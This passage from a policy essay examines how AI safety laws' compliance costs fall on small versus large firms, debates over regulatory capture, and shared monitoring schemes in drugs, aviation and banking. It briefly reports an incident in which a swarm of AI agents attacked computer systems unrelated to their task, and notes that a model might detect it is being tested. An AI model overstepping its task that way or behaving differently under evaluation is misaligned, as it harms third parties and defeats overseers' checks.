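The most direct way to keep small firms in the market is to exempt them from some of the duties. But firms just above the size threshold must then meet all the duties without a multinational's scale. Exemptions also give the public less protection from the exempt firms' products.

### Why the burden peaks at about 500 employees

In the United States, compliance takes the largest share of the wage bill at firms with about 500 employees. The share there is 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest. Trebbi and Zhang worked this out with the legal scholar Michael Simkovic in three steps:

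1. They searched 19,636 work tasks in a government database of occupations and found 829 that have to do with regulation.
2. They estimated how much of each occupation's work consists of those tasks. For compliance officers, it was 34 percent.
3. They applied these percentages to the wages paid at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014.

For example, a 20-person company might employ one compliance officer and 19 programmers who do no compliance work. If everyone earns $60,000, the company spends about $20,600 of its $1.2 million wage bill on compliance, or 1.7 percent.

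The measure tracks changes in the law. It rose at credit card issuers after a 2009 law limited their fees, and fell at oil and gas companies after Congress exempted them from some environmental rules in 2005. One weakness is that it gives an occupation the same percentage in every firm, although an engineer at a small firm may do more paperwork than one at a large firm. To address this, Trebbi and Zhang checked 14 million job advertisements and found that mid-sized firms also asked for the most compliance skills within the same occupation.

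Fixed costs help explain why the burden falls above 500 employees. Large firms can leave compliance to specialists, whose share of the work almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000. Below 500 employees, the burden rises with size, which fixed costs can't explain. Tiered rules, which exempt small firms or require less of them, could produce that rise. So could uneven enforcement, if inspectors rarely visit small firms and those firms comply less as a result.

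To test these explanations, Trebbi and Zhang sorted the tasks by whether firms spent more on them after agencies issued new rules or after agencies hired more enforcement staff. Tasks that respond to new rules account for 0.55 of the 0.57 percentage points that separate the smallest firms from those with about 500 employees. Spending on tasks that respond to enforcement hardly varies with firm size.

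The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* concludes that different requirements for small and medium-sized firms explain 97 percent of the gap. That overstates their role, because the same tasks also account for practically all of the decline between mid-sized firms and the largest ones, which exemptions for small firms can't explain. The calculation is evidence against uneven enforcement, but it doesn't separate exemptions from fixed costs. Better evidence for exemptions is that new requirements raised compliance spending much less at the smallest firms than at medium-sized and large ones.

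The measure also leaves out work by outside lawyers, accountants and consultants, so it could understate the burden on small firms. In industry surveys cited by Trebbi and Zhang, outside advisers account for 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing. To close the gap with 500-employee firms, the smallest firms would have to outsource about a third of their compliance work while the larger firms outsourced none. That is unlikely on average, but a 20-person software company without a lawyer could easily outsource a third. The figures also omit the one-time cost of setting up a compliance system.

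### Who pays in full under AI law

The American pattern depends partly on exemptions that small AI providers in the EU mostly don't have. The AI Act gives smaller firms simpler documentation, quality systems scaled to their size and lower caps on fines, but it does not reduce their monitoring or incident-reporting duties. The smallest providers will therefore probably bear the heaviest burden relative to their revenue.

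Before July 2026, most of the EU's concessions applied only to firms within the SME limit of 250 employees. ACT, a technology trade group, wanted lawmakers to extend them because it expects many of its members to outgrow that limit long before they have a large platform's compliance staff. The small mid-cap category now covers firms with up to 749 employees, including those of the size at which the burden on American firms peaks. An 800-person maker of recruitment software still gets neither the simpler documentation nor the lower cap on fines, so it is treated the same as a multinational that may have a hundred times its revenue. ACT also complains that lawmakers changed the legal text but provided few templates or tools.

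The American state laws distinguish more sharply between large and small developers. In California, a start-up training a frontier model must publish basic information about it even before earning any revenue, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site. The start-up must also report incidents, but most other duties start at $500 million in revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lawmakers raised it to $500 million in response to opposition, and dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030.

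A developer whose annual revenue has just passed $500 million now has the same duties as Google. If complying cost $5 million a year, it would take about 1 percent of that developer's revenue and a negligible share of Google's.

The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, including sales unrelated to AI. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the law passed, cites an estimate of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Any of them would take on the full duties if it trained a frontier model, but not if it licensed one and adapted it. According to the post, nearly all would license a model anyway because training one is expensive. The threshold therefore probably adds little to their dependence on the leading developers.

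Mid-sized firms matter for concentration because they are often the strongest challengers to the market leaders. In a market where two leaders have 35 percent each, three mid-sized firms have 8 percent each, and six small firms have 1 percent each, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of concentration is 2,648. It would fall to 2,264 if the small firms doubled their shares by taking equally from the two leaders, and to 1,832 if the mid-sized firms did so instead. A law that helps small firms start but discourages them from growing could therefore preserve the number of firms while the leaders keep most of the market.

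### Staying below the threshold

A firm near a threshold may decide not to cross it, because growth pays off only if the profit on the extra sales exceeds the added compliance cost. To break even, the firm needs extra revenue equal to that cost divided by its profit margin on those sales.

The table uses an assumed margin of 20 percent. The first two rows use the upper cost estimate for the AI Act, €137,000 a year, as if the whole cost began at the threshold. The third row uses the hypothetical $5 million cost.

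| Revenue at which the duty starts | Yearly cost of crossing | Extra revenue needed | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €137,000 | €685,000 | 69% |
| €150 million | €137,000 | €685,000 | 0.5% |
| $500 million | $5 million | $25 million | 5% |

A low threshold could hold a firm back for years, whereas a fast-growing AI developer with $500 million in revenue might increase that revenue by another 5 percent within a month.

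The best-known evidence comes from France, where companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Tax records show far more companies with 49 employees than with 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used this difference in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* to estimate that the rules cost the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour and reduce welfare by the equivalent of 3.4 percent of GDP. Small firms gained because they avoided the rules and could hire at lower wages when larger firms needed fewer workers.

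But the bulge may reflect under-reporting rather than companies staying small. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) counted employees from payroll records, which are hard to manipulate, and the bulge disappeared. Many companies had 50 or more employees but declared fewer. The share that under-reported jumped from about 50 to 70 percent around the threshold.

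Declaring fewer employees seems to have helped companies avoid having a works council. The share of companies that had one, or were trying to elect one, jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared number of employees passed 49. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, conclude that the threshold may have had only limited effects on companies' growth.

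American accounting law is a closer parallel to AI audits. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, many public companies need an outside auditor to check their internal controls, but those with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors are exempt. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2021) found unusually many companies just below this threshold and two others, at $25 million and $700 million, but only in years when the thresholds applied. They estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company 4.1 percent of its market value.

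Ewens and colleagues found that companies stayed below the thresholds mainly by replacing shares with debt, without changing their operations. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) had found a more harmful response to the $75 million threshold, with some companies staying below it by investing less and paying out more cash to shareholders.

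The exemption seems to have protected newcomers. Ewens and colleagues estimate that a company backed by venture capital had a 0.95 percent chance of going public in an average year after 2000. Without the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chance would have been only slightly higher, at 0.96 percent, because many candidates were small enough to be exempt. Removing all the regulatory costs they measured would have raised it to 1.4 percent, and those costs explain only 7.4 percent of the decline since before 2000.

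AI developers may have similar incentives. Brookings reports concerns that they will stop just short of 10<sup>26</sup> operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. Splitting up a company wouldn't help, because California adds together the revenue of affiliates. Stopping a training run at 99 percent of the computing threshold would be easier and probably do little harm to the model. But Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that later fine-tuning also counts toward the threshold, so the developer would have to limit its updates too. Outsiders can't easily check how much computing a developer has used, and under-reporting could be as tempting as it was in France.

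### Size as a substitute for risk

The main objection to size thresholds is that a small developer can release a dangerous model. *More on SB 53* argues that a model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". California's legislature partly accepted this argument, writing in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

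How well a company's size indicates the harm it could cause depends on the type of harm. If a CV-screening tool is biased, a supplier with 50 customers affects far fewer applicants than one with 5,000, so size is a reasonable guide to the total harm, though not to the risk each applicant faces. But if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a single user may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the developer's revenue is almost no guide to the danger. If the developer has published the model's weights, it also can't take them back.

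Lawmakers could set the threshold in other ways, which would age differently as training gets cheaper:

| Basis | Example | As training gets cheaper | Effect on small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU, 10<sup>26</sup> in California and New York | Covers more ordinary models and misses more dangerous ones | Mostly exempt at first, but more may cross the threshold later |
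| Capability | Whether a model can help design malware | Still covers dangerous models | Have to pay for tests to find out whether they are covered |
| Use | The EU's list of high-risk uses | Stays the same | Covered from the first sale |
| Whole company | $500 million in revenue | Misses dangerous models from small developers | Exempt until they grow |

Developers can estimate how much computing power they will use before they start training, and it is usually a better indicator of what a model can do than revenue is. The Institute for Law & AI prefers thresholds based on computing power, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models exceeded California's threshold.

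A fixed computing threshold goes out of date in two ways. Suppose a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs $100 million. If the price of computing halves, the same run costs $50 million and more developers can afford to cross the threshold. If better methods also cut the computing needed for a given capability to a tenth, an equally dangerous model costs $5 million and needs only 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below California's threshold. The Institute for Law & AI adds that developers can train small models on the output of larger ones, or let a model compute for longer when it answers.

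Lawmakers can update the threshold, but that takes time. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a state department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the scope through regulations, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

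A capability threshold would keep up with technology better than a size threshold. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a law firm's summary of an expert report for the state, describes a system based on a model's abilities, accessibility, uses and behaviour in adversarial tests. A small model that helps design malware would face scrutiny, while a larger one for business analytics might not. But a start-up would have to pay for testing even if its model proved harmless. The tests could also miss dangers, especially if a model can detect that it is being tested.

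Thresholds based on use work well for products such as CV-screening software, where the danger comes from the decision the software influences. However, they also cover many small firms, which then face the fixed costs of compliance. They fit general-purpose models poorly because a developer can't foresee every use.

California applies most of its duties only to developers that exceed both a computing threshold and a revenue threshold, so the duties don't cover a dangerous model if either the computing power used or the developer's revenue is too low. If California applied these duties based on computing power alone, as the EU does for the most capable models, they would also cover the few start-ups that can afford to train very large models. They still wouldn't cover dangerous models that need little computing power.

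Duties can also vary with the incident instead of the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind the law firm's summary, suggests starting with a short list of reportable events and asking for more documentation for more severe incidents. It argues that companies have reporting costs only when something goes wrong, but this argument leaves out the fixed cost of being ready to spot an incident.

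The same report suggests that developers could earn an exemption from mandatory incident reporting if they test a model sufficiently before release and publish a summary of the results. This would reward careful developers of any size. But like approval before release, it would make start-ups pay for testing before their first sale. Faults that appear only in real use might also go unreported.

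## What large developers' support for safety rules shows

Several companies already covered by frontier AI laws have been asking for stricter ones. Critics take this as a sign that such laws protect large developers, since a firm would be unlikely to ask for a rule that raises its costs unless the rule raised its rivals' costs more. If they are right, knowing who supports a law is enough to predict its effect on competition.

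### How a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it to their own benefit, for example by keeping out newcomers. Economists call this *regulatory capture*. Steven Salop and David Scheffman made a related argument in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit when its competitors' costs rise, even if its own costs rise too.

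Regulatory capture and rules that burden small firms most can each occur without the other. Lawmakers who think only of safety can write a rule that is hardest on small firms, and a captured regulator can be lenient with the whole industry, which raises no firm's costs.

Suppose a multinational makes €5 million a year in profit from CV-screening software and a small rival makes €100,000. The rival's customers pay €1 million a year, and the multinational could serve them for €600,000. A monitoring duty then costs each firm €150,000 a year.

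| Situation | Multinational's profit | Small firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | €5,000,000 | €100,000 |
| Both pay €150,000, and the small firm closes | €5,250,000 | None |
| The small firm finds a way to comply for €50,000 and stays | €4,850,000 | €50,000 |
| The law exempts the small firm | €4,850,000 | €100,000 |

The multinational gains €250,000 if the duty forces the small firm to close and all its customers switch to the multinational. Otherwise the multinational loses €150,000. A fixed yearly cost doesn't change what the small firm spends on serving one more customer, so it helps the multinational only if the small firm leaves the market or never enters it.

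A rule that raises unit costs can help a firm even if no competitor leaves the market. In the earlier model of quantity competition, where the price is 100 minus total sales, two firms with unit costs of 40 each sell 20 units and make a profit of 400. If a rule adds 2 to the large firm's unit cost and 10 to the small firm's, the large firm sells 22 units and its profit rises to 484, while the small firm's profit falls to 196 and the price rises from 60 to 64. In this model, a firm gains whenever the rule raises its rival's unit cost by more than twice as much as its own.

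### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's replies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set off this year's dispute over motives with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The September essay proposed three steps:

- Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
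- Governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian states.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators. Amodei said the matter was urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of agents, in an incident involving OpenAI, had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

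David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, answered that the labs were free to slow down without any help. He objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also objected to an approval process that would override product liability. In his view, liability and market pressure already discipline developers.

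On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI improves itself. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), Stanton notes that Democratic leaders want an AI bill and that their party takes control of Congress in January.

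Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He described the requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if those labs sell a single family of models, and said the requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

Sacks's September and November charges describe different kinds of self-interest. The cartel alleged in September would spare its members an expensive race, and it could do so without driving out any small firms. The November charge holds only if small firms bear costs. It also partly concerns the cost of assessing each system, because a company with a hundred custom models might need a hundred assessments while a large lab needs only a few.

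Whether the November charge is right depends on which models a law would cover. Amodei's outline is for legislation on frontier models, and the three state laws cover almost no small custom models. But VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that users can download and modify. If Congress acted on that concern and covered small models on the same terms, Sacks's argument would be much stronger.

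Amodei says Anthropic's motive is to start a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers and competitors then copy them. Amodei acknowledges that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field. The September essay says a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic could read that phrase as an admission of commercial motives, but it could equally be an attempt to persuade companies that would never agree to fall behind.

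### Who would lose from a slower race

Some critics grant that the concern may be genuine. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, likewise thinks the proposal may be sincere but would also be strategically useful to the frontier labs. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that having the most capable model may be a poor sales pitch for a company spending billions to achieve it.

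In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) argues that the timing of the big American labs' support for safety rules is suspicious, because they are losing some of their commercial lead to cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

A slowdown would be an odd way to hurt those competitors, however, because Chinese developers would have time to catch up if it bound only American labs. Amodei also wants to keep export controls, which do raise rivals' costs by making it harder for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips. His reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

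Duties after release could hurt open-weight developers more than a slowdown would, because these developers can't easily monitor or withdraw models that others run. A law that required every developer to do both would favour companies that host their own models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. How these companies' preferred bills treat published weights could therefore help show whether they are using safety law against open-weight rivals.

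### A bill that safety advocates found too weak

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. This time the company's critics complained that the rules were too soft, comparing them with the FRONTIER Act, the July successor to the Great American AI Act draft.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects to three parts of the draft:

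- **Evaluators:** They could certify themselves, with no standards or licence. The lawyer Charlie Bullock expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.
- **Blocking a model:** The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would weigh the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.
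- **State laws:** The bill would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI, and would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim also finds that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act, including with better provisions on company security. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft lets labs pay their own evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

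*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a public reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that Anthropic would revise the draft to give states a larger role. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. Mowshowitz was not persuaded and thought the clause on blocking put Anthropic's business interests first.

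This complaint is in tension with Sacks's, because cheap audits by self-certified evaluators would do little to raise smaller rivals' costs. Requiring such audits could still be capture in Stigler's sense, with an industry writing lenient rules for itself. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes how this can happen when lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate. In Cimino's account, which fits this description, Anthropic wrote the draft after policymakers asked what its ideas would look like as a bill.

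Anthropic also had a reason to fear the government that was unrelated to competitors. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company suspend access to its newest models (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). After that, Anthropic might well want a court to decide the next such case.

### When large developers opposed safety bills

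If safety rules reliably helped large developers, those developers should have welcomed California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train, which very few start-ups could have afforded. It would have required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California and that Congress should handle frontier safety. Anthropic first asked for amendments. After the legislature made some of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though Anthropic was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned a competing developer, supported the bill. The venture capital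 firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed it, so the largest developers and the investors in start-ups that might challenge them were mostly on the same side. Newsom vetoed the bill.

The companies split again over SB 53, a less demanding bill. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That request suggests a desire for one set of rules more than a plan to burden start-ups.

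Some companies have called for regulation while resisting specific rules. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that the most powerful models should need a licence. The next month, Time published documents showing that OpenAI had earlier lobbied EU officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk.

Large companies still disagree about whether to create a national regulator. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national regulator was a flawed idea.

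This record rules out the simple claim that large developers favour safety rules because they are large, but their positions could still reflect self-interest. A leading developer may gain from a rule that would hold back a large company trying to catch up, so self-interest could lead the two to take opposite sides.

### Evidence that could separate the motives

Public statements are weak evidence, because a company would say it cared about safety whether or not it did. Its position on particular clauses reveals more:

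| Choice | A company that wants to burden rivals | A company worried about safety | A company that wants one national rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempting small developers | Opposes it | Opposes it if their models are dangerous | Has little reason to care |
| Cheap compliance tools for small firms | Opposes or ignores them | Supports them | Has little reason to care |
| Strict duties only for the largest developers | Opposes them, unless its main rivals are large | Supports them | Accepts them if they replace state laws |
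| Overriding state laws | Depends on whom they exempt | Accepts it for a stronger federal law | Wants it even for a weak federal law |

A large developer's opposition to exempting small firms fits two of these motives. Its position on public funding for cheap compliance tools is a better test, because such tools would make small firms' products safer without driving the firms out of the market. If a large developer asked Congress to cover start-ups but opposed that funding, its position would be hard to defend.

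For the third row, Anthropic's record favours the charitable reading, because by supporting SB 53 it accepted a direct cost that most start-ups avoid. For the last row, the leaked draft is harder to reconcile with Cimino's promise of a very strong federal standard.

Voluntary safety measures are also limited evidence that a developer's support for rules is sincere. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic has postponed releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, which costs money and which rivals don't have to match. But the R Street Institute describes crypto exchanges that built large compliance systems and then lobbied for licences that would require them. Similarly, a company that already employs embedded evaluators would lose little if the law required every developer to have them.

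American lobbying disclosures list the issues and bills a company lobbied on and the money it spent, but not its position on each clause. Letters to legislators, proposed amendments and leaked drafts are therefore more useful.

### Motive and effect

A law's effect on the market can't be inferred from a company's motives for supporting it. In the example at the start, the €150,000 duty closes the small firm whether the multinational lobbied for it out of greed, out of fear of an accident, or not at all. If the law exempts the small firm, the multinational still pays €150,000, whatever its motives. The outcome depends on who has to pay, how much of the cost is fixed, and where the customers go. Suspicion of a company's motives is a good reason to read the definitions and exemptions in its bill closely, but the bill's effect has to be judged from its text and the market.

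A large company's opposition to a rule is also an unreliable sign of how the rule will affect its market position. Large American technology companies lobbied to soften the GDPR before the EU adopted it, yet Google's share of the market for website vendors rose when the law took effect.

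## Shared monitoring as a remedy

Shared monitoring keeps the work and spreads its cost across firms, whereas an exemption lowers a small firm's costs by removing some of the work. A tool, database or organization carries out part of the duty for many firms at once, so 50 providers of CV-screening software no longer need 50 separate sets of test CVs. How much small firms save depends on how much of the work is the same for every firm and on whether they can join the arrangement. In banking, most small firms have not joined one.

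### What firms can pool

| Shared part | Example for CV screening | What stays with each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting portal | One form that reaches every authority concerned | Recognizing an incident and reporting it in time |
| Incident database | Faults in other firms' tools, without names | Checking its own product for the same fault |
| Test suite | Pairs of CVs that differ only in age, sex or name | Running the tests and acting on the results |
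| Detection tools | Software that flags a drop in one group's scores | Its logs, and knowledge of its customers' jobs |
| Expert review | Specialists who advise on unclear cases | The decision to correct or withdraw the product |

Test suites are the easiest part of monitoring to share, because providers can use the same tests on different tools. For example, any provider can test its CV-ranking tool with two CVs that are identical except that one applicant is 31 and the other 58. Logs are the hardest to share, because only the provider and the customer involved can find out why scores changed. If scores for older applicants drop in March, the tool may have become biased, or a large customer may have started hiring for a job that requires a recent qualification.

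Legal responsibility also stays with the provider, as it does when a contractor does the monitoring. The provider still has to correct faults that the shared tests missed.

### What each firm pays

Suppose monitoring costs each of 50 providers €100,000 a year, and 60 percent of that pays for work that one team could do for all of them. If they share a €60,000 team, each firm pays €1,200 for it and €40,000 for the work it still does itself, a total of €41,200. For a firm with €1 million in revenue, monitoring costs fall from 10 percent of revenue to 4.1 percent.

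Nearly all of the firm's remaining cost comes from work it does itself. If 50 more firms joined, each member would save only another €600, so the pool would help its members more by taking over another task.

The €60,000 estimate is low, because a team that serves 50 firms has to support different products, protect everyone's data and settle disagreements. But pooling would save money even if the team cost much more. At €600,000 a year, each firm would pay €52,000 in total, and the savings would disappear only at €3 million.

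Firms can also split the cost by revenue. Suppose 49 members have €1 million in revenue each and the other, a multinational, has €951 million:

| Arrangement | Each small firm pays | The multinational pays |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm monitors alone | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| €60,000 team, equal split | €41,200 | €41,200 |
| €60,000 team, split by revenue | €40,060 | €97,060 |
| €600,000 team, equal split | €52,000 | €52,000 |
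| €600,000 team, split by revenue | €40,600 | €610,600 |

With the cheap team, a split by revenue saves a small firm €1,140 a year compared with an equal split. The multinational pays more than twice as much as under an equal split, but still €2,940 less than if it monitored alone, so it has a reason to stay. With the expensive team, it would pay six times its cost of monitoring alone, and would leave unless the law required it to take part. The 49 small firms could then divide the team's €600,000 cost among themselves and pay about €52,200 each in total, so they can manage without the multinational's money, though they may still need its data.

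Pooling would prevent some exits but not all. In the earlier example of nine CV-screening companies that just break even, a compliance cost of €137,000 each forced two to leave the market. If the nine pooled 60 percent of that work and split the cost of doing it once, each would spend about €64,000, and one would leave.

### Drug safety, hip implants and aviation

In American drug regulation, a shared system can replace work by individual firms. In 2007, Congress ordered the FDA to actively monitor drug safety after approval. The resulting system, Sentinel, went into full operation in 2016. Insurers and health systems keep their patients' records on their own computers, in a common format. When the FDA wants to know whether a drug causes strokes, for example, it sends them a program to run and gets back summary results. The FDA decides which questions to ask and pays for Sentinel, partly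 with fees from drug companies.

A small drug maker doesn't have to join, because Sentinel covers its product anyway. By law, the FDA can order a company to run a safety study after approval only after finding that incident reports and the agency's own surveillance can't answer the question. A good shared system can therefore spare a small company an expensive study.

Sentinel has been less useful for medical devices, because an insurance claim usually shows that a patient received a hip implant but not which model. Shared monitoring of AI would have the same problem if employers' records didn't show which version of a tool ranked each applicant.

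Registries fill that gap for some implants. Australia's orthopaedic surgeons run a joint replacement registry that records which implant each patient receives and whether it later has to be replaced. The government recovers the registry's cost from the companies that sell the implants. The registry found an unusually high rate of repeat surgery for the ASR hip, made by the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009 and worldwide in 2010. Because hospitals supply the data, the registry covers small manufacturers on the same terms as large ones, although a rarely used implant takes longer to judge. A small manufacturer can also show cautious buyers its good record in the registry.

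The FAA, the American aviation regulator, pays for a confidential reporting system that NASA runs. The FAA had started its own program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has no such power and took over in 1976. NASA removes names before adding a report to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

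The system has run for 50 years and received well over a million reports. A pilot at a charter company with two planes can use it as easily as one at a large airline, and neither employer pays. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is. An AI version would suit near misses, such as a biased update that a provider caught before any employer used it, better than the serious incidents that companies must report by law.

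### Three attempts by banks

Banks have a strong reason to pool their monitoring, because launderers spread their transactions over several banks and each bank sees only its own part. An estimated €16 billion is laundered in the Netherlands every year (AML Intelligence, 2023). Five Dutch banks, four large or medium-sized and one small (Triodos), founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to look for patterns across their payments. Together they handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*. In late 2023, TMNL was still broadening its membership.

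By then the banks' joint venture had a legal problem. Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) explains that the banks were counting on a change in Dutch law when they signed the shareholder agreement in July 2020. Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan* says the planned change would have let banks outsource only the generation of alerts. Each bank would still have had to investigate its own alerts, much as each CV-screening provider would have to investigate its own incidents.

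ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* reports that the financial intelligence unit, the central bank and two ministries supported the project, but the privacy authorities did not. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, one member cited the data protection authority's warning of unprecedented mass surveillance. The member also noted that the Council of State, which advises on bills, had recommended dropping joint monitoring.

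The EU then adopted a new regulation on money laundering. A newspaper reported in February 2024 that TMNL's set-up conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*. In July the banks reached the same conclusion and wound TMNL down (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). The Dutch financial intelligence unit thought this "premature" (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Dutch FIU laments 'premature' wind down of TMNL*). The unit may have been right, since the new EU rules seem to leave more room for sharing data (Projective Group, 2025, *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert*).

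Invidem, a Nordic company, pooled the earlier step of collecting and checking information about business customers. Six large banks founded it in 2019 and funded it equally, according to Nordea, one of the six. The European Commission examined the venture under EU merger rules because the banks would control it jointly. BIIA's *Nordic banks' agreement on one KYC standard a unique advantage* explains that other banks would be able to buy the data. A small bank could therefore use the service without paying a sixth of the cost, but as a customer it would have no vote on standards or prices.

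Agreement on those standards was hard to reach even among six similar banks. At the launch, Invidem's chief executive called the issues "incredibly complex", according to RegTech Analyst's *Invidem launches KYC services in the Nordics*. The savings from such ventures are also uncertain. Vixio's *KYC Utilities* cites an estimate by the consultancy Capgemini that they can save up to half the cost of collecting customer data, but considers such figures tenuous. Even that saving would be much smaller than the 60 percent of all monitoring costs in the example above, because it applies to only one task.

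COSMIC is a platform on which banks in Singapore share information about suspicious business customers. The country's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), owns and operates it and developed it with six large banks, as Central Banking's *MAS consults on 'Cosmic' risk info-sharing platform* reports. MAS launched it in April 2024 under a law passed the year before (MAS, 2024), whereas TMNL never had such a legal basis. The law sets out when banks may share information and how they must protect legitimate customers, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023*.

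In COSMIC's first year, the shared information led banks to close more than 1,150 suspicious accounts and helped uncover two suspicious networks, according to *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* (Sun, 2026). The number of closed accounts doesn't show how many customers were criminals, or how many accounts the banks would have closed anyway. *Public-private partnerships for financial information sharing* (Dolan and Bergin, 2025), a review of similar partnerships between banks and authorities, found that governments consider them largely effective because they bring in more and better information, though these governments take part in the partnerships they are judging.

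Small banks are still waiting to join COSMIC. In answer to a parliamentary question, Lawrence Wong (2024), then chairman of MAS, said COSMIC started with six major banks to test the platform and build trust, since participants have to be confident that others will protect their customers' information. MAS now plans to expand the platform within two years, but to "additional major banks", according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026).

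| System | Who runs it | Who pays or contributes | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | FDA | Government and drug companies' fees | Covered without joining |
| Australian joint registry | Surgeons' association | Implant companies, through the government | Covered without joining |
| Aviation reporting | NASA | FAA | Their staff can report free of charge |
| TMNL | The founding banks' joint company | The banks | One small founder |
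| Invidem | Six large banks | The same banks, equally | Could buy data |
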